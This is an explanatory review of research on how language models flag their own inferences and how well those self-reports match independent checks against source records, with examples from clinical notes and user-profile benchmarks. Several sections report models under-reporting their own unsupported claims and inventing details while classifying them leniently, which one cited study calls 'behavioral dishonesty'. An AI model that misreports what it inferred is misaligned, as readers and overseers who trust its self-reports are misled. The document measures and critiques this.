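# Model self-reports of inference and independent checks against source records

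## What it means for a claim to be stated, inferred or absent from the record

Language models summarise documents, answer questions about them and use them to fill in database fields. Their output in these tasks should be based on a particular text or body of data, called the *source record*, such as a patient's notes or what a user has told an assistant. Models often add material that is not in the source record. Some of it follows from the record, some is a reasonable guess and some has no basis in the record, but it all looks alike in the output.

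To tell a model's additions from the rest, a user can ask the model to mark the statements it inferred, or someone can compare every statement with the record after the model has finished. For both methods, it has to be clear what counts as being in the record.

### Five claims about one patient

The following patient record is invented.

> 72-year-old man. Takes metformin 500 mg twice daily. Walks with a cane. His daughter drove him to the appointment.

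Suppose a model summarises these notes and its summary contains the five claims below. A *claim* is one statement that a reader can check separately. When a model fills in a form or a database, each filled field is a claim.

| Claim in the output | Category | Ground in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Takes metformin 500 mg twice daily | Stated | The same words |
| Takes 1,000 mg of metformin a day | Entailed | Two doses of 500 mg make 1,000 mg |
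| Has type 2 diabetes | Plausible inference | He takes a drug whose main use is type 2 diabetes |
| Lives with his daughter | Unsupported | She drove him to one appointment |
| Walks unaided | Contradicted | He walks with a cane |

A claim is *stated* if the record contains it, even in different words. For example, a record that lists "metformin 500 mg twice daily" states the claim "500 mg of metformin, two times a day". An *entailed* claim does not appear in the record but must be true if the record is true. A *plausible inference* is likely given the record, but not certain. Most people on metformin have type 2 diabetes, for instance, but doctors also prescribe the drug for other conditions, such as prediabetes. An *unsupported* claim has no real basis in the record, and a *contradicted* claim cannot be true if the record is true.

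Whether a claim is plausible or unsupported is a matter of degree. A daughter who drives her father to the doctor is perhaps a little more likely to live with him than a daughter picked at random. That is weak evidence for claiming that they live together, but no rule sets how much evidence would be enough.

*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) defines several of these categories formally for sentences in a summary. A sentence that the document logically implies is Explicitly-Supported if every event, relation or state in it has an equivalent in the document, and Implicitly-Supported if not. A sentence is Contradicting if the document implies its negation. Most earlier annotation schemes put all other sentences in one category. The paper divides them into Out-Dependent sentences, which the document and outside knowledge together imply, and Fabricated sentences,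 which they do not. In its example of an Out-Dependent sentence, an article reports that the golfer Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket, and a summary credits him with six wins at the Masters Tournament. Confirming this requires knowing that the Masters winner receives a green jacket. On average, about 9% of the sentences that models wrote for the paper's benchmark were Out-Dependent.

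For the invented record, "takes a biguanide" would be Out-Dependent, because metformin belongs to that class of drugs. The claim that the man has diabetes is Fabricated under a strict reading of the definitions, because knowing what metformin is for does not establish why he takes it. This awkwardly puts it in the same class as the claim that he lives with his daughter.

*The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) separates those two. Its benchmark, MirageBench, gives a model three facts about a user and has it write something personal, such as a dating profile. It then sorts the resulting claims into four classes. Grounded claims restate the facts, Reasonable claims go one common-sense step further, Stereotype claims rely on the habits of a group instead of evidence about the person, and Fabricated claims have no basis. The diabetes claim would be Reasonable, which the benchmark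 counts as acceptable. The same summary can therefore get a worse score under one scheme than under the other, even when every claim is labelled correctly.

### Truth, support and origin

It is easy to run together whether a claim is true, whether the record supports it, and how the model arrived at it.

If the man in the example does live with his daughter, that claim is true but still absent from the record, because nobody could learn it from those four sentences. A claim can also be stated in the record and false. If he stopped taking metformin last month and nobody updated the notes, "takes metformin 500 mg twice daily" is one such claim. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives an example in which a text dates the founding of Google to 2001 and a model answers 1998, which is correct but unfaithful to the text.

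MirageBench labels each claim separately for support and accuracy. It judges support only by the three revealed facts, and accuracy by a fuller profile of the user that the model never saw. A lucky guess is therefore labeled both correct and fabricated, rightly, because the model had no grounds for it.

Origin is harder to establish, because the output does not show it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that names Berlin as the capital of Germany and cites a document containing that fact. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may already have had the answer from training (its *parametric knowledge*) and then attached a document that agrees. The paper calls the second case post-rationalisation. Because the citation is the same in both cases, the paper counts a citation as faithful only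 if the document supports the statement and also causally affected it.

*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) shows how loose the tie between an answer and its cited source can be. A small open model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The experimenters then pasted four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman television episode and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the television episode instead, even though it still had the Ledger article. On three sets of questions about Wikipedia material, between 9% and 15% of this model's cited claims had their citations move to the text with the planted words in this way.

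Another approach is to ask the model directly. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, call the reply a *source report*. Their models answered "Paris" to a question about the capital of France whether the accompanying document gave that fact or was about something else. They reported the document as their source in the first case and their own knowledge in the second. A source report is a claim about how the model produced an answer, so it can be wrong even when the document supports the answer. It can also force a choice between the two sources when an answer draws on both. The claim that the patient has type 2 diabetes, for example, most likely combines the name of the drug from the notes with its usual purpose from training.

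### Attribution and hallucination

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard account of support. A statement s is *attributable to identified sources* if the system supplies a passage P with it and a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to P, s". For the invented record, a hearer would affirm "According to the notes, he takes 1,000 mg of metformin a day", but a strict hearer would not affirm "According to the notes, he has type 2 diabetes". Rashkin and colleagues told their annotators to be strict and to assume nothing beyond the text.

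A strict test of attribution can still allow inference. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a claim that George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. They count it as attributable to a passage that gives only his date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the month of release, November 1968. The claim has to make sense on its own before anyone applies the test, so "he was 25 years old" must first become a full sentence about Harrison and the album. For this reason, their annotators judged whether they could understand an output before they saw the source. The annotators did not judge whether the source was correct, because Rashkin and colleagues deliberately treat source quality as something to measure separately.

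The weak point is the generic hearer. Ding and colleagues object that real annotators differ in background, so a golfer and a non-golfer will give different verdicts on the green jacket. A pharmacist and a layperson would also disagree over "takes a biguanide". Rashkin and colleagues concede that such differences affect judgements in practice. The objection seems right, and it means that a verdict on support depends partly on what the judge is allowed to know, as well as on the claim and the record.

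Output without support is more commonly called *hallucination*. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) applies the word to any span of a summary that the source document does not support, except what a reader can infer from the document. An *intrinsic* hallucination misrepresents material in the document, and an *extrinsic* one adds material from outside it. The paper's main example is a news article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London. A summary that calls his rival Sadiq Khan a former mayor contains an intrinsic hallucination. A summary that dates the election to 2016 contains an extrinsic one because the article never mentions the year, even though the date is correct.

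By these definitions, "walks unaided" is intrinsic and the diabetes claim is extrinsic. "Lives with his daughter" is arguably intrinsic, since it takes the daughter from the record and gives her the wrong role. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) later defined an intrinsic hallucination as any output inconsistent with the input, including output that the input merely fails to support, and an extrinsic hallucination as output inconsistent with the training data. Under the later definitions, all three claims about the patient are intrinsic, and a plain factual error may not be a hallucination at all. For example, if a model's training data end in September 2023 and it gives Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics, its answer is out of date but consistent with what it learned. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) observes that the choice of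 definition directly shapes what a benchmark measures. Rates of "extrinsic hallucination" from 2020 and 2025 may well measure different things.

Researchers also disagree about whether a true addition is a fault. In the summaries of BBC articles that Maynez and colleagues examined, over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous, but they argued for accepting factual ones that improve a summary. In *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021), Cao, Dong and Cheung were more favourable, finding much of the hallucinated content consistent with world knowledge and useful as background. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) agrees that such additions could improve summaries. This work concerns summarisers much older than current models, so the numbers do not apply to current ones. The argument for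 accepting true additions might still apply, depending on the reader. Someone reading the news gains from being told the year of an election, but a doctor reading a summary of patient notes needs to know whether a colleague recorded diabetes or a program guessed it, even if the guess is correct.

### Flags and checks

An *inference flag* is a label that a model puts on its own claim to mark it as inferred rather than stated. The model can add the flag when it makes the claim or afterwards. One MirageBench prompt asks a model to list what it can conclude about a user, tag each item "directly_stated" or "inferred", and explain briefly. A second prompt gives the model its finished text and the three facts, and asks it to extract and classify every claim.

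A *source check* is a separate step after generation that compares each claim with the record. The *checker*, which may be a program, a model or a person, splits the output into claims, looks in the record for an *evidence span* (the passage offered as support for a claim), and decides whether that passage is enough. The evidence span for the daily dose is "Takes metformin 500 mg twice daily". The best available span for the claim that the patient lives with his daughter is "His daughter drove him to the appointment", which is not enough.

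MirageBench uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which is not one of the models under test, as its checker. The checker is given the user's request but instructed not to treat it as evidence. For example, a dating profile more or less requires a line about the partner its owner hopes to meet, but if the three facts don't mention this, the line still counts as fabricated.

The flag "inferred" describes how a model reached a claim, but researchers score these flags by comparing them with the source record. A checker has only the output and the record, so it can judge whether the record supports the claim but not how the model reached it.

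An *unflagged inference* is a claim that the record does not state and that is not marked as inferred. It causes harm when a reader or a program later takes it for recorded fact. If "type 2 diabetes" goes into a diagnosis field without a flag, the next clinician sees a diagnosis, and a program that counts diabetic patients includes the patient. Rovai (2026), in *Comparability in the public olfactory record*, encountered this problem while extracting laboratory settings from published chemistry studies. Some derived values have much stronger support than others, and a user who cannot tell them apart will treat the weakest like the strongest. A fabricated value is harder to notice than a missing one because it looks just like a measurement. *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark built on people's long-running conversations, dropped 2,654 of 7,176 candidate claims about the participants, or 37%,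 and 1,508 of those cited no evidence. The rejects included attributes that nobody had stated and aspirations recorded as facts, which would otherwise have gone into the answer key used to score models. An assistant with a memory can also keep such claims. In a small pilot with two simulated users, Sun and colleagues saw GPT-5.5 keep "urban professional lifestyle" in its profile of a user who later described a first pleasure trip to a big city.

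### How researchers score the labels

*Recall* is the share of unstated claims that the model flags. *Precision* is the share of flagged claims that are unstated. Four of the five claims about the patient are unstated. A model that flags only the diabetes and the living arrangement has a recall of 2/4, or 50%, and a precision of 2/2, or 100%. A model that flags all five has a recall of 100% and a precision of 80%, but its flags don't help a reader tell stated claims from unstated ones. If the claim that follows from the record by simple arithmetic doesn't need a flag, the first model's recall rises to 2/3.

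*Cohen's kappa* measures how far two sets of labels agree beyond what chance would produce. It equals (p − c)/(1 − c), where p is the observed share of agreement and c is the share expected by chance, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Subtracting chance agreement matters most when one label dominates. If two people each mark 90 of 100 claims as stated and 10 as unstated, and agree on 90 of the claims, the agreement expected by chance is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is only 0.08/0.18, about 0.44.

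Sun and colleagues compared their checker with a human annotator on 400 claims, 100 from each of the four classes the checker had assigned. The two agreed 95% of the time on whether a claim was acceptable (Grounded or Reasonable). Chance agreement in this balanced sample is 50%, which makes kappa 0.90. Over all four classes, kappa was 0.863, and 29 of the 41 disagreements were between neighbouring classes, where the definitions are least precise.

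*AUROC* applies when a model or checker gives each claim a score, such as a degree of doubt, instead of a yes or no. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case, here an unsupported claim, scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose two unsupported claims get doubt scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three supported claims get 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Of the six ways to pair an unsupported claim with a supported one, the unsupported claim scores higher in five, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving all five would not change it. A model can therefore rank its doubtful claims well and still give them all doubt scores that are far too low.

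## How accurate and consistent a model's own flags are

An inference flag is accurate if someone who compares the claim with the source record reaches the same verdict. It is consistent if the model gives the claim the same flag again, for instance in a second run or with a reworded prompt. Consistency doesn't show that the flags are right, because a model that labels every claim "stated" is perfectly consistent but has a recall of zero for inferences.

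If a model's flags are inconsistent, some of them must be wrong. Suppose a model twice labels the same 100 claims as stated or unstated, and the two runs differ on 20 claims. Each claim is either stated or unstated, so one of the two labels on each of those 20 must be wrong. The two runs therefore contain at least 20 errors among 200 labels, an average error rate of at least 10%. This calculation doesn't require an answer key, so consistency is much easier to measure than accuracy.

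### The MirageBench self-audit

Sun and colleagues tested accuracy with MirageBench, a benchmark of 150 fictional users, each with a profile of 15 attributes. The model gets three facts about each user, which typically reveal the user's job and one or two hobbies and leave about 12 attributes unknown. For example, it learns that Alex Chen is a software engineer at a startup in Seattle, went rock climbing last weekend, and has a cat called Pixel that knocked over a cup of coffee. Fifty of the users fit common stereotypes, fifty defy them (one is a male kindergarten teacher who competes in powerlifting), and fifty do neither.

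Each model writes six things for each user, for a total of 900 responses per model: a dating profile, a weekend itinerary, a letter of recommendation, a suggestion for a $100 birthday gift, a description of the user's home, and an answer to what stresses the user most. In a separate turn, the *self-audit*, the model sorts every claim it finds in its own response as Grounded, Reasonable, Stereotype or Fabricated. The outside judge, Claude Opus 4.7, then independently extracts and sorts the claims in the same response. It labelled 143,616 claims from 12 models.

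The main measure is the *over-inference rate*, the share of claims classed as Stereotype or Fabricated. The table gives this rate from the models' self-audits and from the judge. The last column is an AUROC for how well the self-audit ranks a model's own responses from better to worse.

| Model | Self-reported over-inference | Judged over-inference | AUROC within the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.0% | 48.7% | 0.58 |
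| GPT-4o-mini | 20.1% | 45.1% | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 33.0% | 44.6% | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 40.8% | 45.4% | 0.78 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.1% | 41.1% | 0.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.6% | 35.4% | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.2% | 35.1% | 0.74 |
| Qwen3.6-plus | 45.4% | 44.5% | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.4% | 38.5% | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 49.0% | 37.6% | 0.61 |
| GLM-5.1 | 49.6% | 40.2% | 0.77 |
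| Kimi-K2.5 | 58.2% | 43.1% | 0.81 |

Averaged over the 12 models, the two rates are close, at 40.1% and 41.6%, but they can differ widely for individual models. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, put 13.0% of its claims in the two unacceptable classes, while the judge put 48.7% there. Kimi-K2.5 put 58.2% of its claims in those classes, while the judge put 43.1% there. Three models under-report by more than 11 points, six over-report by 6 to 15 points, and three are within 5 points of the judge.

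Identical totals don't mean that the individual labels match. Gemini 3 Flash and the judge both flagged 41.1% of claims, but they could have flagged entirely different claims.

The self-reported rate also leaves out claims that the model labels Reasonable. The label's full name in the self-audit prompt is "INFERRED_REASONABLE", so a model that uses it has still marked the claim as inferred. Qwen3-8B's rate was 13.0%, but it may have recognised many of the other 87% of claims as inferences and overrated how well the three facts supported them. For a reader who only wants to know what the record states, that would be a much smaller fault than presenting them as stated. On average, the judge called 25.9% of claims Grounded, so an ideal inference flag would mark about 74% of them.

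The judged rates varied widely with what the models had to write, from 27.0% for birthday gifts, where a model can work from a stated hobby, to 57.8% for descriptions of the user's home. The rate was 48.2% for letters of recommendation, because a convincing letter has to credit someone with achievements and the facts contain hardly any. The rate was lower for users who defy stereotypes (37.0%) than for those who fit them (44.8%), and this held for all 12 models.

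Two of the six prompts ask outright for a guess, one about what the user's home looks like and the other about what stresses the user. Sun and colleagues give "your apartment probably has a modern, functional design" as an example of over-inference, although "probably" already signals that the model is guessing. The benchmark counts whether the facts support a claim, whether or not it is hedged. A model that summarises patient notes has far less reason to invent anything, so there is little reason to expect a rate near 42% there.

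### Comparing models by their self-reports

Among the 12 models, those that reported less over-inference tended to be judged to over-infer more. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings is −0.60, on a scale from 1 (same order) to −1 (reverse order). Sun and colleagues call this the Self-Monitoring Inversion and present it as their most striking result. If this held generally, a low self-reported rate would suggest that a model over-infers more than others.

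The evidence for this correlation is weak because it comes from only 12 models. A permutation test, which randomly shuffles the pairing of the two rates, gave a p-value of 0.044, just under the usual cut-off of 0.05. A bootstrap, which redraws the 12 models with replacement and recalculates the correlation each time, gave a 95% interval from −0.90 to +0.06, which includes zero. The models also aren't independent of each other, since three come from OpenAI and two each from Google, DeepSeek and Qwen. Allowing for this changes the interval to −0.87 to +0.14. Sun and colleagues call the result exploratory.

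In the published rates, the four models with the lowest self-reported rates (Qwen3-8B, GPT-4o-mini and the two DeepSeek models) also have the four highest judged rates. Among the other eight models, the correlation between the two rates is +0.29. Eight models are too few to put much weight on that figure alone, but it suggests that the inverse relationship is a feature of those four models more than of language models in general.

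Sun and colleagues attribute the pattern to differences in how strictly models label their own claims. Suppose two models both write that a software engineer's home has a modern, functional design. In the self-audit, a strict model calls this a stereotype and a lenient one calls it a reasonable inference. Over hundreds of responses, two models that invent details equally often can report very different rates. The results fit this explanation well. The judged rates span 14 points and the self-reported rates span 45, so differences in what the models wrote can't account for most of the variation in the self-reports.

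But strictness alone would produce a correlation near zero, not a negative one. To explain the negative correlation, Sun and colleagues add that models that recognise their weak inferences may also make fewer of them. Claude Opus 4.6 fits this explanation, with a self-reported rate above 40% and the second-lowest judged rate. Kimi-K2.5 does not, because it has the highest self-reported rate and still over-infers slightly more than the average model.

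If strictness varies this much, the model with the lowest self-reported rate may simply be the most lenient labeller. That is reason enough not to choose between models by their self-reports, whatever the true sign of the correlation.

### Ranking responses from one model

A model's strictness presumably varies less from one response to the next, so its self-audit might still show which of its responses are worst. To test this, Sun and colleagues split each model's responses at the median judged rate and measured how well the self-reported rate separates the worse half from the better half. The AUROC ranges from 0.58 for Qwen3-8B to 0.83 for Qwen3.6-plus, and nine of the 12 models reach at least 0.74. One of the nine, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had usable data for only 617 of its 900 responses.

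Models that over-report can rank their responses well or poorly. Kimi-K2.5 overstates its rate by the widest margin, but its self-audit still ranks its responses usefully, with an AUROC of 0.81. GPT-5.4-nano also overstates its rate, and its AUROC is only 0.61, so it is not very good at flagging the right claims. Sun and colleagues recommend setting a separate threshold for each model, which requires a set of judged examples from that model.

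All of these results are for whole responses. A reader needs an inference flag to identify which of a dozen claims in a response is invented, and a response-level score can't do that even when its AUROC is high.

Differences between tasks may also account for some of the ranking. Descriptions of homes contain far more over-inference than gift suggestions, so a self-audit that detected only the type of text would score above 0.5. Calculating the AUROC separately for each of the six tasks would remove this advantage.

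MirageBench can't show how accurate the labels are for individual claims, because the self-audit and the judge split the text into claims separately. GPT-5.5 found about 34 claims per response in its own writing where the judge found 12, and Qwen3-8B found about 10 where the judge found 14. Sun and colleagues therefore compare only percentages, which they take to be stable regardless of how finely the text is split.

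Splitting a response into more claims leaves its over-inference rate unchanged only if supported and unsupported passages are split equally finely. A response with six supported claims and four unsupported ones has an over-inference rate of 40%. If a model splits each of the four unsupported claims in two, the rate becomes 8 out of 14, or 57%, although the text hasn't changed. Differences in splitting could explain some of the gap between self-reported and judged rates. They also mean that the benchmark yields neither recall nor precision for individual flags.

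### How far to trust the judge

The judged rates also contain errors. In the validation sample of 400 claims, the judge was more lenient than the human annotator. Of the 100 claims that the judge classed as Reasonable, the annotator labeled 14 as Stereotype or Fabricated. Of the 200 that the judge classed as Stereotype or Fabricated, the annotator accepted only 6. The sample had equal numbers from each class, so the results need reweighting to match the full data. After reweighting, the annotator's over-inference rate would be about 45.5%, roughly four points above the judge's.

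A four-point shift would leave the models' order unchanged if it were equal for every model, but an uneven shift could easily change it, since five of the 12 judged rates lie between 43% and 46% and the annotator saw only about 33 claims per model on average. The judge and Claude Opus 4.6, which has the second-lowest judged rate, are also both from Anthropic. That low rate may well be accurate, but a second judge from another company would be a useful check. Sun and colleagues leave a second judge and more annotators to future work. With only one annotator, nobody knows how often two people would agree on these labels.

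The judge and the models also worked from different instructions. The self-audit prompt defines Grounded by the three facts but omits the warning in the judge's prompt that the user's request is not evidence. If a user asks for a weekend itinerary, a model could reasonably treat "is planning a weekend trip" as something the user told it, but the judge has to call it fabricated. Claims like this raise the judged rate without showing that the model misread its own text.

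### Asking for inferences directly

Models appear to do much better when the task is only to list inferences. When MirageBench asked models for a tagged list of conclusions about the user, the judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of the items incorrect, depending on the model. On average, this is 38.6 points below the over-inference rate in the writing tasks. Sun and colleagues conclude that models know which inferences are unwarranted when asked, but make them anyway when nobody is checking. They call this gap a form of "behavioral dishonesty".

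That conclusion is hard to draw because the two rates come from different sets of claims. When a model compiles a list, it chooses what to include and can keep to safe items, such as that Alex Chen owns a cat. When it writes a letter of recommendation, it more or less has to mention achievements. A list of safe items therefore doesn't show how the model would classify the claims in its letter. The self-audit asks models to classify those claims, and they objected to between 13% and 58% of them.

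The rates may measure different properties. The judge uses the label "incorrect" to rate a claim's accuracy, not whether the source supports it. If the figures of 0.7% to 4.6% count that label, they miss most invented details. For example, a profile that doesn't mention lighting can't show that "the apartment has warm lighting" is incorrect, but the same claim would count as over-inference in the writing tasks.

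The model has already tagged every item on its list as "directly_stated" or "inferred", so a more direct test would be to compare those tags with the three facts. The share of incorrect items doesn't measure the tags' accuracy, since an item can be a sound inference and still be wrongly tagged "directly_stated".

### Consistency across prompts and models

To measure how consistent inference flags are, an experimenter would have a model flag the same list of claims several times. MirageBench has only one self-audit per response, so it can't show whether a second would give the same labels. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (Murin, 2026) provides evidence on a related judgement, using hospital discharge summaries. The models filled in 17 fields on whether a summary documents things like acute kidney injury or a referral to cardiac rehabilitation, answering "yes",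 "no" or "not documented" for each.

These labels require the model to work out whether the record addresses a point, but they are not inference flags, because the model isn't describing how it reached a claim. The notes on the invented patient don't mention smoking, so the smoking field should read "not documented", and "no" would be right only if the notes said that he doesn't smoke. A model that enters "no" anyway has inferred that he doesn't smoke because the notes don't mention it, and the database then shows this unflagged inference as a finding.

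Murin wrote three prompts for the same 17 fields. One describes the task in continuous prose, another has the model quote relevant passages before it answers, and the third is a questionnaire. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4-nano, processed the same 1,500 summaries with each prompt. Murin calculated Cohen's kappa for every pair of prompts on 16 of the fields, leaving out one because "yes" was too rare. The median kappa was 0.69 for the small model and 0.68 for the large one.

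Most disagreements between prompts were about whether the summary documented an answer at all. In a larger set of 6,500 summaries processed by the small model, 68.6% of disagreements were "no" against "not documented", 29.4% were "yes" against "not documented", and only 1.9% were "yes" against "no". When Murin merged "no" and "not documented" without running the models again, the median kappa rose to 0.81 for the small model and 0.91 for the large one.

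The merged labels are good enough for identifying which patients had a kidney injury. They can't be used to tell what the record states, because they combine explicit denials with missing entries. About 98% of the original disagreements between prompts were about whether the point was documented. A model has to make much the same judgment when it separates stated claims from inferred ones.

The larger model was no better at this overall. Its agreement between prompts was 42 points higher than the smaller model's on cognitive impairment but 30 points lower on referral to cardiac rehabilitation. With "no" and "not documented" merged, the larger model's agreement was higher on both fields, by 19 and 17 points. Murin interprets this to mean that the larger model is more consistent about whether something is present, but slightly less consistent about separating an explicit "no" from a lack of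 documentation.

The figure of 0.69 may overstate the models' consistency. In an early round, the questionnaire often produced different answers from the other two prompts, such as "no" for cognitive impairment where the others produced "not documented". Murin had a model rewrite the questionnaire to reduce such differences, which cut the targeted disagreements from 547 to 75. Three people who wrote prompts separately, without this step, would probably get less agreement. Even after the rewrite, in a field for mental status, the small model treated a missing assessment as a sign of normal function more often with the questionnaire than with the prompt that asked for quotations.

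Changing the model had a larger effect than changing the prompt. When the small and large models used the same prompt, the median kappa between them was only 0.32 to 0.43, depending on the prompt. It rose to about 0.7 with the merged labels. The models also had to choose the main reason for each admission from 47 categories. Switching prompts changed the large model's choice for about one summary in eight, while switching models changed the choice for close to half.

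If every admission had a single correct category, at least one of the two models would be wrong on nearly half of the summaries, and their average error rate would be at least 23%. The true minimum is lower because some admissions have more than one defensible main reason. Still, replacing the model in a hospital's extraction system could change more labels than rewriting the instructions from scratch.

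Murin ran both models at temperature zero, which makes a model choose the most likely next word every time. The results don't show how much the labels would vary between runs of the same prompt at the higher temperatures that chat assistants often use. The study also had no human labels, so the figures measure only whether the prompts and models agree, and they can agree on a wrong answer.

### Verbal confidence

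Researchers have looked more closely at the consistency of another self-report, *verbal confidence*, in which a model gives a number or phrase for how likely its answer is to be correct. Unlike an inference flag, it doesn't show whether a claim was inferred. A model could be 95% confident that a man on metformin has type 2 diabetes, and the claim would still need a flag because it is an inference. Verbal confidence does show how much a self-report can depend on how someone asks for it.

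In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) measured the confidence of five small Qwen2.5 models in three ways. The models gave a whole number from 0 to 100, chose one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", or decided whether to answer at all when a correct answer earned one point, a wrong one lost two and a pass scored nothing. The researchers specified beforehand that the three measures should correlate at 0.60 or more if they reflected one stable quantity. The Spearman correlations were 0.13 between the number and the label, −0.07 between the number and the decision to answer, and 0.25 between the label and the decision.

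One reason for the weak correlation is that the models' stated confidence barely varied. It was 90 or higher in 13,121 of 15,000 cases, which leaves little for another measure to correlate with. The models also acted against their stated confidence. A correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 2, so answering gains points on average whenever the chance of being right is above two thirds. A model that is at least 90% confident should therefore always answer, but the models declined to answer in 26.8% of the cases where they gave a confidence of 90 or higher.

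A low average error can hide this sort of problem, much as the average self-reported rate does in MirageBench. Ghosh and colleagues compared two signals on 842 questions, of which the models got about 28% right. One was verbal confidence, rescaled to match the models' actual accuracy, and the other was the agreement among ten sampled answers to the same question. Verbal confidence had the smaller calibration error, meaning it stayed closer to the actual share of correct answers, but mostly because it stayed near the overall average. Agreement among the samples scored twice as high on a measure of how well each signal separates right answers from wrong ones.

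A model's stated confidence can also be nearly the same for every answer and barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, found that Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, gave near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of trivia questions. It answered 57.2% of them correctly, and its confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.554, where 0.5 is chance. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten responses per question from three other small models. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a confidence below 0.5, and wrong answers also clustered at a few high values. Repeated runs of such a model will often give similar confidence values because it rarely uses the rest of the scale.

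Larger models do better. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) found that Gemma 3 27B used both ends of the scale, although it leaned towards high confidence. Its AUROC was 0.71 when it chose among ten phrases and 0.73 when it gave a number from 0 to 100. Overall, its confidence was about equally informative in both formats, though the same answer could still have received different ratings in each.

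In *Look It Up* (2025), GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet each gave similar confidence scores for the same 100 questions under two wordings of the request, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.88. Both wordings asked for a number between 0 and 1, so this was an easier test than the one the small Qwen models failed. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) also found that larger models' confidence is more stable across prompts.

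The near-zero correlations from the Qwen2.5 models are therefore a poor guide to the strongest current models. Murin's results give some reason to doubt that inference flags also become more stable with size. The larger model was no more consistent than the smaller one on the full set of labels, because of the cases where it had to distinguish an explicit "no" from a record that didn't mention the subject.

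## What a model draws on when it reports where an answer came from

The reliability of a model's report of where an answer came from depends on the information the model uses to make it. If the model compared its answer with the document whenever someone asked for the source, the report would amount to a source check. If it instead relied on information left over from producing the answer, the report might show how the answer came about, but it could also repeat any mistake the model made at the time.

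Afendulev and colleagues tested three explanations. In the first, the model rereads the document when asked and reports it as the source if it contains the answer. In the second, the model compares the answer with its own knowledge and reports the document as the source if it would not have produced that answer without it. In the third, answering the question leaves a trace in the model's stored state, and the model reads that trace when asked.

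All three explanations often predict the same report. Suppose a document gives Tokyo as the capital of France and the model, told to follow the document, answers "Tokyo". The document contains the answer, the model's own knowledge contradicts it, and a trace of the computation would point to the document. To tell the explanations apart, the experimenters had to alter the model's stored state after it answered and before they asked about the source.

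### The key-value cache

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, every layer of the model computes and stores two lists of numbers, a *key* and a *value*. When the model processes a later token, it uses the stored keys to identify which earlier tokens are relevant and draws information from their values. This store, the *key-value cache*, saves the model from reprocessing the whole conversation for each new token.

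The numbers a model caches for a token depend on everything that came before it. "What is the capital of France?" therefore has different cache entries after a document about Tokyo than after a sentence about snow. The question's entries keep some information about the document even if someone deletes the document's own entries. An experimenter can use this to change which document the model can read while preserving the state in which it answered, or to change that state while keeping the document.

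### Changing the document after the answer

Afendulev and colleagues tested four open models, two from the OLMo 3 family and two from Qwen3, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The questions covered 155 simple facts, such as capitals, chemical symbols and who wrote a particular book. The model read a one-sentence document before answering each question. The document gave the right answer, gave a wrong one, stated a fact about something else ("The capital of Canada is Ottawa") or had nothing to do with the question ("Snow melted slowly on the hills"). The instructions were to follow a relevant document even when it contradicted the model's own knowledge, and otherwise to answer from knowledge. The model then had to name its source as "context", meaning the document, or "knowledge".

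In one test, four models read a document saying that the capital of France is Tokyo, and answered "Tokyo". The experimenters then deleted the document from the cache or replaced it with the sentence about Ottawa, and asked each model for the source of its answer. All four models still reported every time that "Tokyo" came from the document. They could quote the replacement in every case, so they had access to it.

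The reverse test had the same result. After a model answered "Paris" from memory, the experimenters inserted a document stating that Paris is the capital of France, but the model still reported its own knowledge as the source. Rereading can't be the whole explanation, because a model that relied only on rereading would have changed its report in both tests.

The results were almost as clear when Wikipedia paragraphs replaced the one-sentence documents. Between 98.4% and 100% of the "context" reports remained after the document was removed, and inserting a document with the answer never produced a new "context" report.

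### Transplanting the question and answer

Afendulev and colleagues next paired conversations that had the same question and answer but different documents. In one, the model had answered "Paris" after reading that Paris is the capital, and reported the document as its source. In the other, it had answered "Paris" after reading the sentence about snow, and reported its own knowledge as the source. They copied the cache entries for the question and answer from one conversation (the donor) into the other (the recipient). The recipient's text, including its document, stayed the same.

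Every report then matched the donor's, in both directions and in all four models. A model whose document stated that Paris is the capital now reported its own knowledge as the source, and a model whose document was about snow reported the document as the source. Transplants between conversations with the same type of document changed nothing. On the Wikipedia paragraphs, 97.2% to 100% of reports matched the donor's.

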